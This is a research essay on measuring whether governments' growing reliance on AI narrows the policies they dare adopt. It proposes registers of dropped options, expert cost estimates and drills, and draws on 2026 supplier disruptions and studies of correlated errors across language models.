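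Most of these measures would show how much a society uses AI, not whether its government feels free to restrict it. A country could get half its GDP from AI and still ban a dangerous system if a rival system could replace it the next day. Complexity is an especially doubtful sign, since tax law was hard to understand long before AI. The effect of democratic procedures on outcomes is closer to policy space, but Kulveit and colleagues do not explain how to calculate that effect.

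By 2026, researchers had measured something narrower. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed real conversations with AI assistants and found people who treated the assistant as an authority, or who seemed to follow its scripts for personal decisions word for word. This is evidence about individuals rather than governments. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework, and suggests only that methods like time-series forecasting might one day detect it.

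Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios do not work out the social mechanisms. The scenarios include feedback that speeds up the loss of influence but none that slows it down, and the people in them hardly resist. As examples of resistance, Jedlička points to the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and to recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. Countries with different institutions may also develop differently.

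This criticism is a little harsh on Kulveit and colleagues, who do explain why firms and governments would adopt AI, but it is fair about how they treat resistance. If Jedlička is right, policy space could shrink, recover and shrink again, and a researcher who expected a steady decline might mistake a temporary dip for a permanent loss. The stricter bills in Congress during 2026 may be an early example of this resistance.

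### Legal authority without a replacement

Suppose a ministry uses an AI system to assess disability claims, and the law lets the minister suspend it at any time. The staff who used to assess claims have retired, and no other supplier's system can read the ministry's records. An official thinks of suspending the system for a month-long safety inspection. She knows that new claimants would get no money that month and would blame the minister, so she doesn't suggest it. The minister has the same legal power as before, but the inspection is now outside the ministry's policy space.

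Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general danger that formal authority could outlast effective influence. But they do not count dependence or temporary delegation as disempowerment. People can take a task back if they have kept a fallback, the expertise to use it and a tested way of switching over. If the ministry had kept fifty trained assessors and practised relying on them, it could still risk the inspection.

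However, fallbacks may disappear early. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace, so the assessors could be gone before the AI system is reliable. In the formal model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), high switching costs also make it less useful to monitor a supplier. A customer who discovers a fault but cannot leave has little means of getting it fixed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse and AI companies' influence as reversible. But Barnett expects dependence to make the effects of that influence worse.

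Some of these conditions already existed in 2026. *Fault Lines* (2026) reports that British local authorities had almost no alternative suppliers of AI, and that Microsoft's contracts since 2018 were worth more than £1 billion, nearly three times those of the next largest supplier, Palantir. *Perils and opportunities of AI for public climate services* (2026) describes climate services as similarly dependent on a few companies, most of them outside Europe, for AI models, chips and cloud computing. These findings show that there are few suppliers, but not that any public body has given up a rule as a result.

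Reliance on AI becomes a worrying constraint on policy when no replacement exists and the government gives up rules it would otherwise want. Reliance on the electricity grid is not generally seen as a loss of self-government, even though no government would switch off the whole grid to inspect it. Engineers can take one power station offline because others cover for it, and governments regulate power companies heavily. A detection programme therefore has to look for missing rules as well as heavy use.

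### Five instruments

The programme in the table is a proposal. It adapts the methods that researchers used in the earlier cases.

| Instrument | Data | Pattern that would signal narrowing | Likeliest false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential register | Every option a ministry considers, and why it drops any of them | Options that would interrupt AI services stop appearing, although the problems remain | The ministry has already dealt with those problems |
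| Expert estimates | Yearly answers to the same questions about the cost of interrupting each service | Costs rise, and longer notice does little to reduce them | Experts with ties to suppliers or users exaggerate |
| Party programmes | Manifesto proposals on AI, alongside surveys of voters | Parties likely to govern drop limits that their voters still want | Parliament has passed the limits, so nobody needs to promise them |
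| Price reactions | Share prices of companies that use AI, when a government proposes a limit | Similar proposals cause larger falls as the years pass | An AI accident prompts the proposal and lowers prices by itself |
| Outages and changes of supplier | Options considered before and after each event | Options disappear after a costly outage, or return once a replacement exists | The event changes what ministers want |

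No single row would be convincing on its own. For example, if options disappeared from the register while experts thought that interruptions were becoming less damaging, fear of disruption would be an unlikely explanation, unless officials did not know what the experts thought.

### A register of dropped options

Officials would record each option as soon as someone raised it. For each one they dropped, they would give the reason and say whether the concern was their own or a supplier had raised it. These records would help distinguish structural power from lobbying, which Fairfield found hard to do from interviews conducted years later.

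The entries would have to stay secret for perhaps ten years, because a list of the rules a government is afraid to adopt would be useful to its suppliers. An independent body such as a national audit office could hold the register and publish yearly totals. But the totals could easily mislead, as an invented example shows.

| | First year | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Options considered | 40 | 20 |
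| Options dropped over feared disruption | 12 | 3 |
| Rejection rate | 30 percent | 15 percent |
| Options that survive this fear | 28 | 17 |

The rejection rate has halved, but the ministry also considers half as many options. Officials may have stopped raising ideas that they have learned their colleagues will reject as too disruptive, and those ideas wouldn't be counted as rejections. A minister who cited the lower rate as evidence that fear of disruption now matters half as much could therefore be wrong.

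Let m be the number of options that officials would have raised five years later but kept to themselves because they feared disruption. The share of options lost to that fear is then

(3 + m) / (20 + m)

If m is zero, the share is 15 percent and the constraint really has loosened. If m is 4, the share is 29 percent, about the same as in the first year. If m is 5, the share is 32 percent and the constraint has tightened. If fear explains all 20 missing options, the share is 23 out of 40, or 57.5 percent. The published totals are therefore consistent with the constraint having either halved or nearly doubled. The first-year figure of 30 percent may also be too low, since officials could already have been keeping quiet then. A register is most useful if it begins before the ministry relies heavily on AI.

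To estimate m, the audit office could follow the original 40 options by name. Some may have become law, and others may have lost their purpose. It could then ask officials in confidence about the rest. It could also give the ministry a list of possible options each year and ask which ones it had considered. Polsby would object if outsiders filled this list with their own favourite policies, so it should include only options that the ministry once considered, a party has proposed or another country has adopted. (Other countries would be less help if they all relied on the same AI systems.)

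Counting policy options can be misleading. A ministry that combined four small proposals into one bill would seem to have lost three options. Officials might also stop writing down awkward ideas once they knew an auditor would read them.

AI could also narrow the range of policies officials consider without making them afraid to propose any. If officials ask an AI system to draft their options and it tends to suggest the same few, other options will be missing because nobody thought of them. The audit office could test for this by giving the same problem to a team working without AI and comparing the two lists.

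### What an interruption would cost

Expert estimates would show whether officials had good reason to be afraid. Each year, the experts should answer the same questions, such as what it would cost to lose a service for a day or a month, and how much six months' notice would help.

Suppose an AI service is worth £2 million a day. If it stops, a fallback takes 10 days to start and then provides 80 percent of the value. A 30-day interruption costs £20 million in the first 10 days and £8 million in the remaining 20, or £28 million in total. Five years later the service is worth £4 million a day, but the fallback starts after one day and provides 95 percent of the value. The same interruption now costs £4 million on the first day and £5.8 million over the other 29, or £9.8 million. The cost to the government has fallen by about two-thirds even though it relies on AI twice as much by value, and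 AI's share of GDP would not reflect that fall.

Officials should answer the same questions separately from the experts. If officials expected a loss of £50 million and the experts expected £10 million, publishing the experts' figure or rehearsing an interruption might widen the policy space without any change in technology.

### Manifestos and share prices

To find limits on AI in party programmes, coders would look for specific promises, such as a power to suspend a system, a licence for new models or a requirement to keep human staff, because an overall left-right score would be of little use. Small parties could again serve as a baseline. Researchers would need to take particular care when using a language model to code promises that would restrict the company that made the model.

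Share prices of the banks, shops and hospital companies that use AI would be a better guide to disruption than those of AI suppliers, which would fall even if a limit on AI only reduced the suppliers' profits. Suppose researchers corrected for how far investors already expected each limit, and found that one limit would cut the users' share prices by 2 percent and a similar one five years later would cut them by 8 percent. Investors would probably think that businesses had become much harder to run without AI. If governments stopped proposing limits, this method would provide no data, and the register would be the better place to look.

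### Two interruptions in 2026

Outages and changes of supplier are useful because they reveal consequences that people could previously only guess at. They can also loosen or tighten the constraint while the same ministers remain in office. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody on 12 June, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

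The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review by the Commerce Department, and access began to return the next day. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) gives the company's cooperation as part of the background. The episode is a weak test of dependence because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days before the order, so few services could have come to rely on it. It is also weak evidence that Washington would interrupt AI services at home, because the order was aimed at foreigners.

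How allied governments react may be more informative. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that these governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on computers they control, keep openly available models in reserve and pool resources with their neighbours. These measures would be ways around the constraint, like the compacts that American states tried to negotiate before 1935. A government that pays for a backup it rarely uses probably feels constrained, though it may also want to support its own technology companies.

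The other interruption lasted longer and affected a customer that relied heavily on the product. Until early 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The company insisted on contract terms barring the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused, and on 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and gave the department six months to stop using its products.

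Many people expected replacing Claude at the Pentagon to go badly. In Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a contractor's chief executive said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel. Others delayed the change, and an official at one federal agency planned to delay it too, hoping for a settlement.

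The change took about half as long as the contractor had estimated. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified work to other models by 10 September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that relying on one model was a mistake. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting that month, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that by mid-October Palantir's technology chief was saying the military had replaced Claude with no operational impact.

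Michael and Palantir had reasons to describe the change as painless, while contractors who had built systems around Claude had reasons to describe it as difficult. The dates also don't reflect all the difficulties of switching. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Still, officials who believed the 12-to-18-month estimate would have overestimated the time they needed, and a more cautious department might have decided not to try.

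The Pentagon could switch because OpenAI, Google and xAI all offered alternatives. It was also a customer that wanted fewer restrictions on AI, not a regulator imposing more. Its experience is good evidence that a government can replace one important supplier, but it provides little evidence about a safety rule that would interrupt every supplier at once.

Governments could study that harder case with planned drills. A ministry might switch off all the AI in one service for a day, after making sure nobody would be harmed, and record how well the fallback worked. If an audit office chose the order of services at random, it could compare those that had held a drill with those still waiting. If officials in the first group began to raise options they had stopped mentioning, that would suggest fear of disruption had been holding them back. But they might also find the drill so unpleasant that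 they raised even fewer options.

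## Comparison when every jurisdiction relies on the same AI systems

Crenson compared Gary with East Chicago, and Campello compared presidents in lean and plentiful years. Both comparisons needed places or periods where the constraint differed in strength. If every government comes to run its services on the same few AI systems, that difference may disappear.

### How much variation a comparison needs

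Suppose researchers score each country's reliance on AI from 0, if no public service depends on it, to 1, if all of them do. They count the limits on AI that each government proposes in a year and estimate how the count changes with reliance. The standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth by chance, is roughly

standard error = σ / (s × √n)

Here n is the number of countries, s is the spread of reliance among them (its standard deviation), and σ is the variation in proposals that reliance does not explain. In this invented example, σ is 2 and the true effect of full reliance is four fewer proposals per government a year.

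| Spread of reliance (s) | Standard error with 100 countries | Countries needed for a standard error of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 10,000 |

With a spread of 0.20, researchers would usually estimate a loss of between two and six proposals. If the spread falls to 0.02, the error is ten times as large, and the estimate could easily be anything from 24 proposals lost to 16 gained. Because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of countries, restoring the original precision would take a hundred times as many, which is more than the 193 members of the United Nations.

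Errors in scoring reliance also distort the estimated effect more when countries have similar levels of reliance. If the scores are typically wrong by 0.02, the estimated effect shrinks by about 1 percent when the true spread in reliance is 0.20, but by half when the spread is 0.02.

If every country scored between 0.85 and 0.95, even a precise estimate would show only what happens when a heavily reliant country becomes slightly more so. To work out what a country with no reliance would do, researchers would have to assume that the effect follows a straight line down to zero. But governments might lose most of their freedom at one point, perhaps when they retire the last staff who could do the work by hand. If every country had already passed that point, the estimated effect could be zero even though the constraint was severe.

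### Countries that influence one another

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. Francis Galton, who was in the audience, asked how many of the societies were independent cases, since some might have copied a custom from their neighbours or inherited it from a common ancestor. Researchers now call this Galton's problem.

For estimating an average, n countries whose outcomes all correlate with one another at ρ are worth only

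n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. At a correlation of just 0.1, a hundred countries are worth about nine. The EU's postponement of its high-risk AI rules changed the date in 27 countries, but a researcher who counted it as 27 decisions to hold back would be counting one decision 27 times.

Anthropologists reduced the problem by sorting societies into about 200 related groups and sampling across them. Political scientists could likewise treat each trading bloc as a single case, though they would have far fewer cases. This approach would still miss how one country's restraint can constrain another. If Germany avoids an AI rule because it expects companies to move to France, France's lack of such a rule is part of what constrains Germany, and comparing the two countries would not reveal the constraint.

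### Similar advice from different models

Officials in two countries can reach the same conclusion without copying each other if both ask the same AI system what is feasible. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) lists four ways such models can help policymakers: collecting, interpreting and synthesising material, and drafting. If a model described an option as unrealistic at any of these stages, officials who accepted that description would share a belief rather than practise strategic restraint, so they would have no fear of a reaction to report in an interview.

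Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Buying AI systems from different companies may not prevent it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if different companies had built them.

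Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 questions about real events to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. An official who checked one model's forecast against another's would therefore get much less independent evidence than it seemed.

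In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 models for the best or most promising response to climate change, using 64 wordings and collecting 50 answers to each. For comparison, they included "base" versions of several models, which developers had not yet tuned to be helpful and safe. The odds of mentioning renewable energy were about 45 times higher in large tuned models than in the smaller base models, while social and political approaches and alternative economic systems were mentioned less often. On poverty and homelessness, large tuned models favoured universal basic income and seldom mentioned reform of landlords or pensions.

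Their design probably exaggerates the narrowing a ministry would see, because many of the prompts asked for a single best solution in one sentence. An official would more likely ask for a list. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to this in *Argument Collapse*, comparing 1,039 short essays by people in 195 New York Times debates with essays by five companies' models on the same questions. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, against 3.4 percent of the models'. When the researchers asked for a varied set of essays, 45 to 82 percent of each model's arguments were unique, but a typical model covered only about half of the different arguments people had made. Together, the five models covered 73.9 percent. The human figures may be unusually high, since newspaper editors tend to invite contributors who disagree.

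The evidence from budgets is more mixed. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, had four models divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany. On average the models gave pensions about 15 percent, while the real share is 40 to 45 percent. Part of that gap arises only because the models also had to fund education, which the reference figures leave out. The American model Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek produced Spanish budgets that correlated at 0.99. But Claude gave Spanish pensions 25.6 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent.

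The shared advice may also differ from what a theory of business power would predict. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) found that models' assumptions about economic policy leaned left and were "remarkably consistent" across models. If officials absorbed those assumptions, their beliefs could converge on policies that investors dislike.

There is much less evidence that people's own ideas have converged. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code submitted to contests on the data science site Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more alike, but Burtch did not find that contestants' approaches to the problems did. Spiro tested whether human forecasts moved towards the models' views after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open both before and after it. After accounting for forecasters and models both moving towards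 the truth, he detected no influence. However, the test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one he estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled. Their errors already resembled the models' before the launch, so officials and AI may agree partly because the models learned from people.

Even real convergence is not necessarily harmful. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether relying on one algorithm makes it more likely that the same people are shut out everywhere, but gives more weight to the objection that several algorithms provide more information than one. Losing that information matters most here, because comparing countries is an attempt to learn from their different choices.

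### How concentrated AI supply is in 2026

Governments do not yet all rely on one supplier. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which sums the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American regulators call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a score of about 1,150 for the use of advanced models in July 2026, roughly what nine firms of equal size would produce. The data come from OpenRouter, a platform that passes requests to many companies' models. Its customers may choose more freely than a ministry with a long contract or a British local authority with hardly any alternative suppliers.

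Concentration looks much higher when Akimitsu groups the developers of advanced models by country, because nearly all of them are American or Chinese. The country-level index rose from 2,977 in 2023 to a provisional 5,539 in 2026. Hardware is even more concentrated. One company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and another does about 90 percent of the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

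Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, reduce dependence on individual suppliers. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found on 3 December that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models. A ministry with its own copy and the chips to run it could keep using the model even if the developer withdrew it.

Many open models have a common origin. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that 69 percent of new adaptations of open models in February 2026 started from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore is also building its national model on Qwen, according to The Decoder. A government with its own national model can therefore still receive much the same advice as its neighbours.

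In 2026, jurisdictions do not all rely on the same AI supplier. The premise of a single shared system is closer to the truth for advice, since models from rival companies make many of the same mistakes. Suppliers also share hardware. A failure at the chip-packaging company would delay new data centres everywhere, but it would not immediately interrupt public services, because chips already in use would keep working.

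### What can replace an unexposed country

Records made now would let a country use its own past as a baseline when no other country can serve as one. Burtch and Spiro could both look for change because they had records from before AI assistants were common. Ministries could preserve dated drafts alongside any register of dropped options. These records would show which options disappeared in later years, but not why, since voters, budgets and wars also change over a decade. Archivists should also keep copies of open-weight models. Researchers could then run a 2036 question through a 2026 model to see whether the advice had changed, which may be impossible with a closed model that its developer has retired.

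Countries that adopt AI later than others provide a temporary baseline. Suppose an early adopter's proposals to limit AI fall from ten a year to six, while a later adopter's fall from ten to nine. If both would otherwise have followed the same trend, the early adopter's reliance on AI accounts for three of its four lost proposals. Some measures of how much countries use AI already exist. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans, 2026) tracked visits to American and Chinese AI sites from 135 countries, though web traffic is a poor guide to which AI systems ministries use.

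This method can identify effects that appear before the second country catches up. It would miss a belief that takes a generation to form. It would also underestimate the effect if the later adopter had already dropped some rules to avoid putting off future suppliers, because its proposals are the baseline and would already reflect anticipation.

Researchers can compare sectors within a country that rely on AI to different degrees. A tax office may depend on AI while the forestry service hardly uses it, and both answer to the same cabinet and voters. If fear of disruption removes five options in tax and two in forestry, the comparison shows a difference of three, which is good evidence of the extra constraint in the reliant sector. But it misses the loss of two options common to both sectors, and it would also miss any effect of a finance ministry that used AI to screen every department's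 plans.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all American agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (PBS NewsHour, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The State, Treasury and Health departments were among those that stopped within days. Agencies were switching to rivals such as OpenAI, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026). Researchers could compare agencies' policy papers from before and after this change of supplier, using agencies that had never relied on Claude as a baseline. The order arose from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which probably had little to do with the other agencies' policy plans.

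A change in the options considered would show that the choice of model matters. If the options stayed the same, the result would be much harder to interpret, because two models that behave similarly could both have been narrowing them. FedScoop describes uses ranging from coding help to office automation, many of which would not affect policy advice.

**Places with a working alternative.** Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. If Swiss ministries could run their services on this model, Switzerland would be a useful baseline for measuring how much the fear of losing a foreign supplier constrains policy elsewhere. It would be a baseline for measuring the effect of AI advice only if the model gave different advice from the systems used elsewhere. That is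 possible, since Peter and colleagues found that ClimateGPT, a specialised model, kept more of the base models' range of ideas than general models did.

Countries that pay for an alternative probably already care more about independence, so they might have proposed more limits on AI anyway. A government could avoid this problem by randomly assigning its policy teams to different models or to none. This would create the variation needed to measure how AI advice affects the teams' work, but not how fear of a national outage affects the cabinet.

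### Measuring with the same models

Researchers will want to use AI to read all these records, as some already do with party manifestos. If their model resembles the one the officials used, it may omit the same options. Suppose there are 100 reasonable responses to a problem and the officials' model omits 30. If the researchers' model also omits 30, but independently, it would include about 21 of the options missing from the officials' model and so reveal most of the gap. If 24 of the omissions were the same, it would reveal only six.

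Kim and Garg's team found a related bias when one model graded others. The grader marked a wrong answer as correct if it had made the same mistake, so it overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. Research on homogenisation faces the same risk. In *Argument Collapse*, a Gemini model judged which arguments overlapped, including those in essays by Gemini. Gemini also scored highest for variety when the researchers asked for it. Two human annotators each agreed with 93 percent of the judge's broad judgements in a sample of 100 pairs, which supports the labels overall but does not rule out a small bias towards Gemini models.

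Using several models would help less than it appears, because their errors correlate. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) describes a common prediction that researchers who rely on the same model will make more similar analytic choices, so even separate teams might make the same mistakes. It would be safer to compare the models' lists with those of a team working without AI, while there are still officials who learned to do the job without it.
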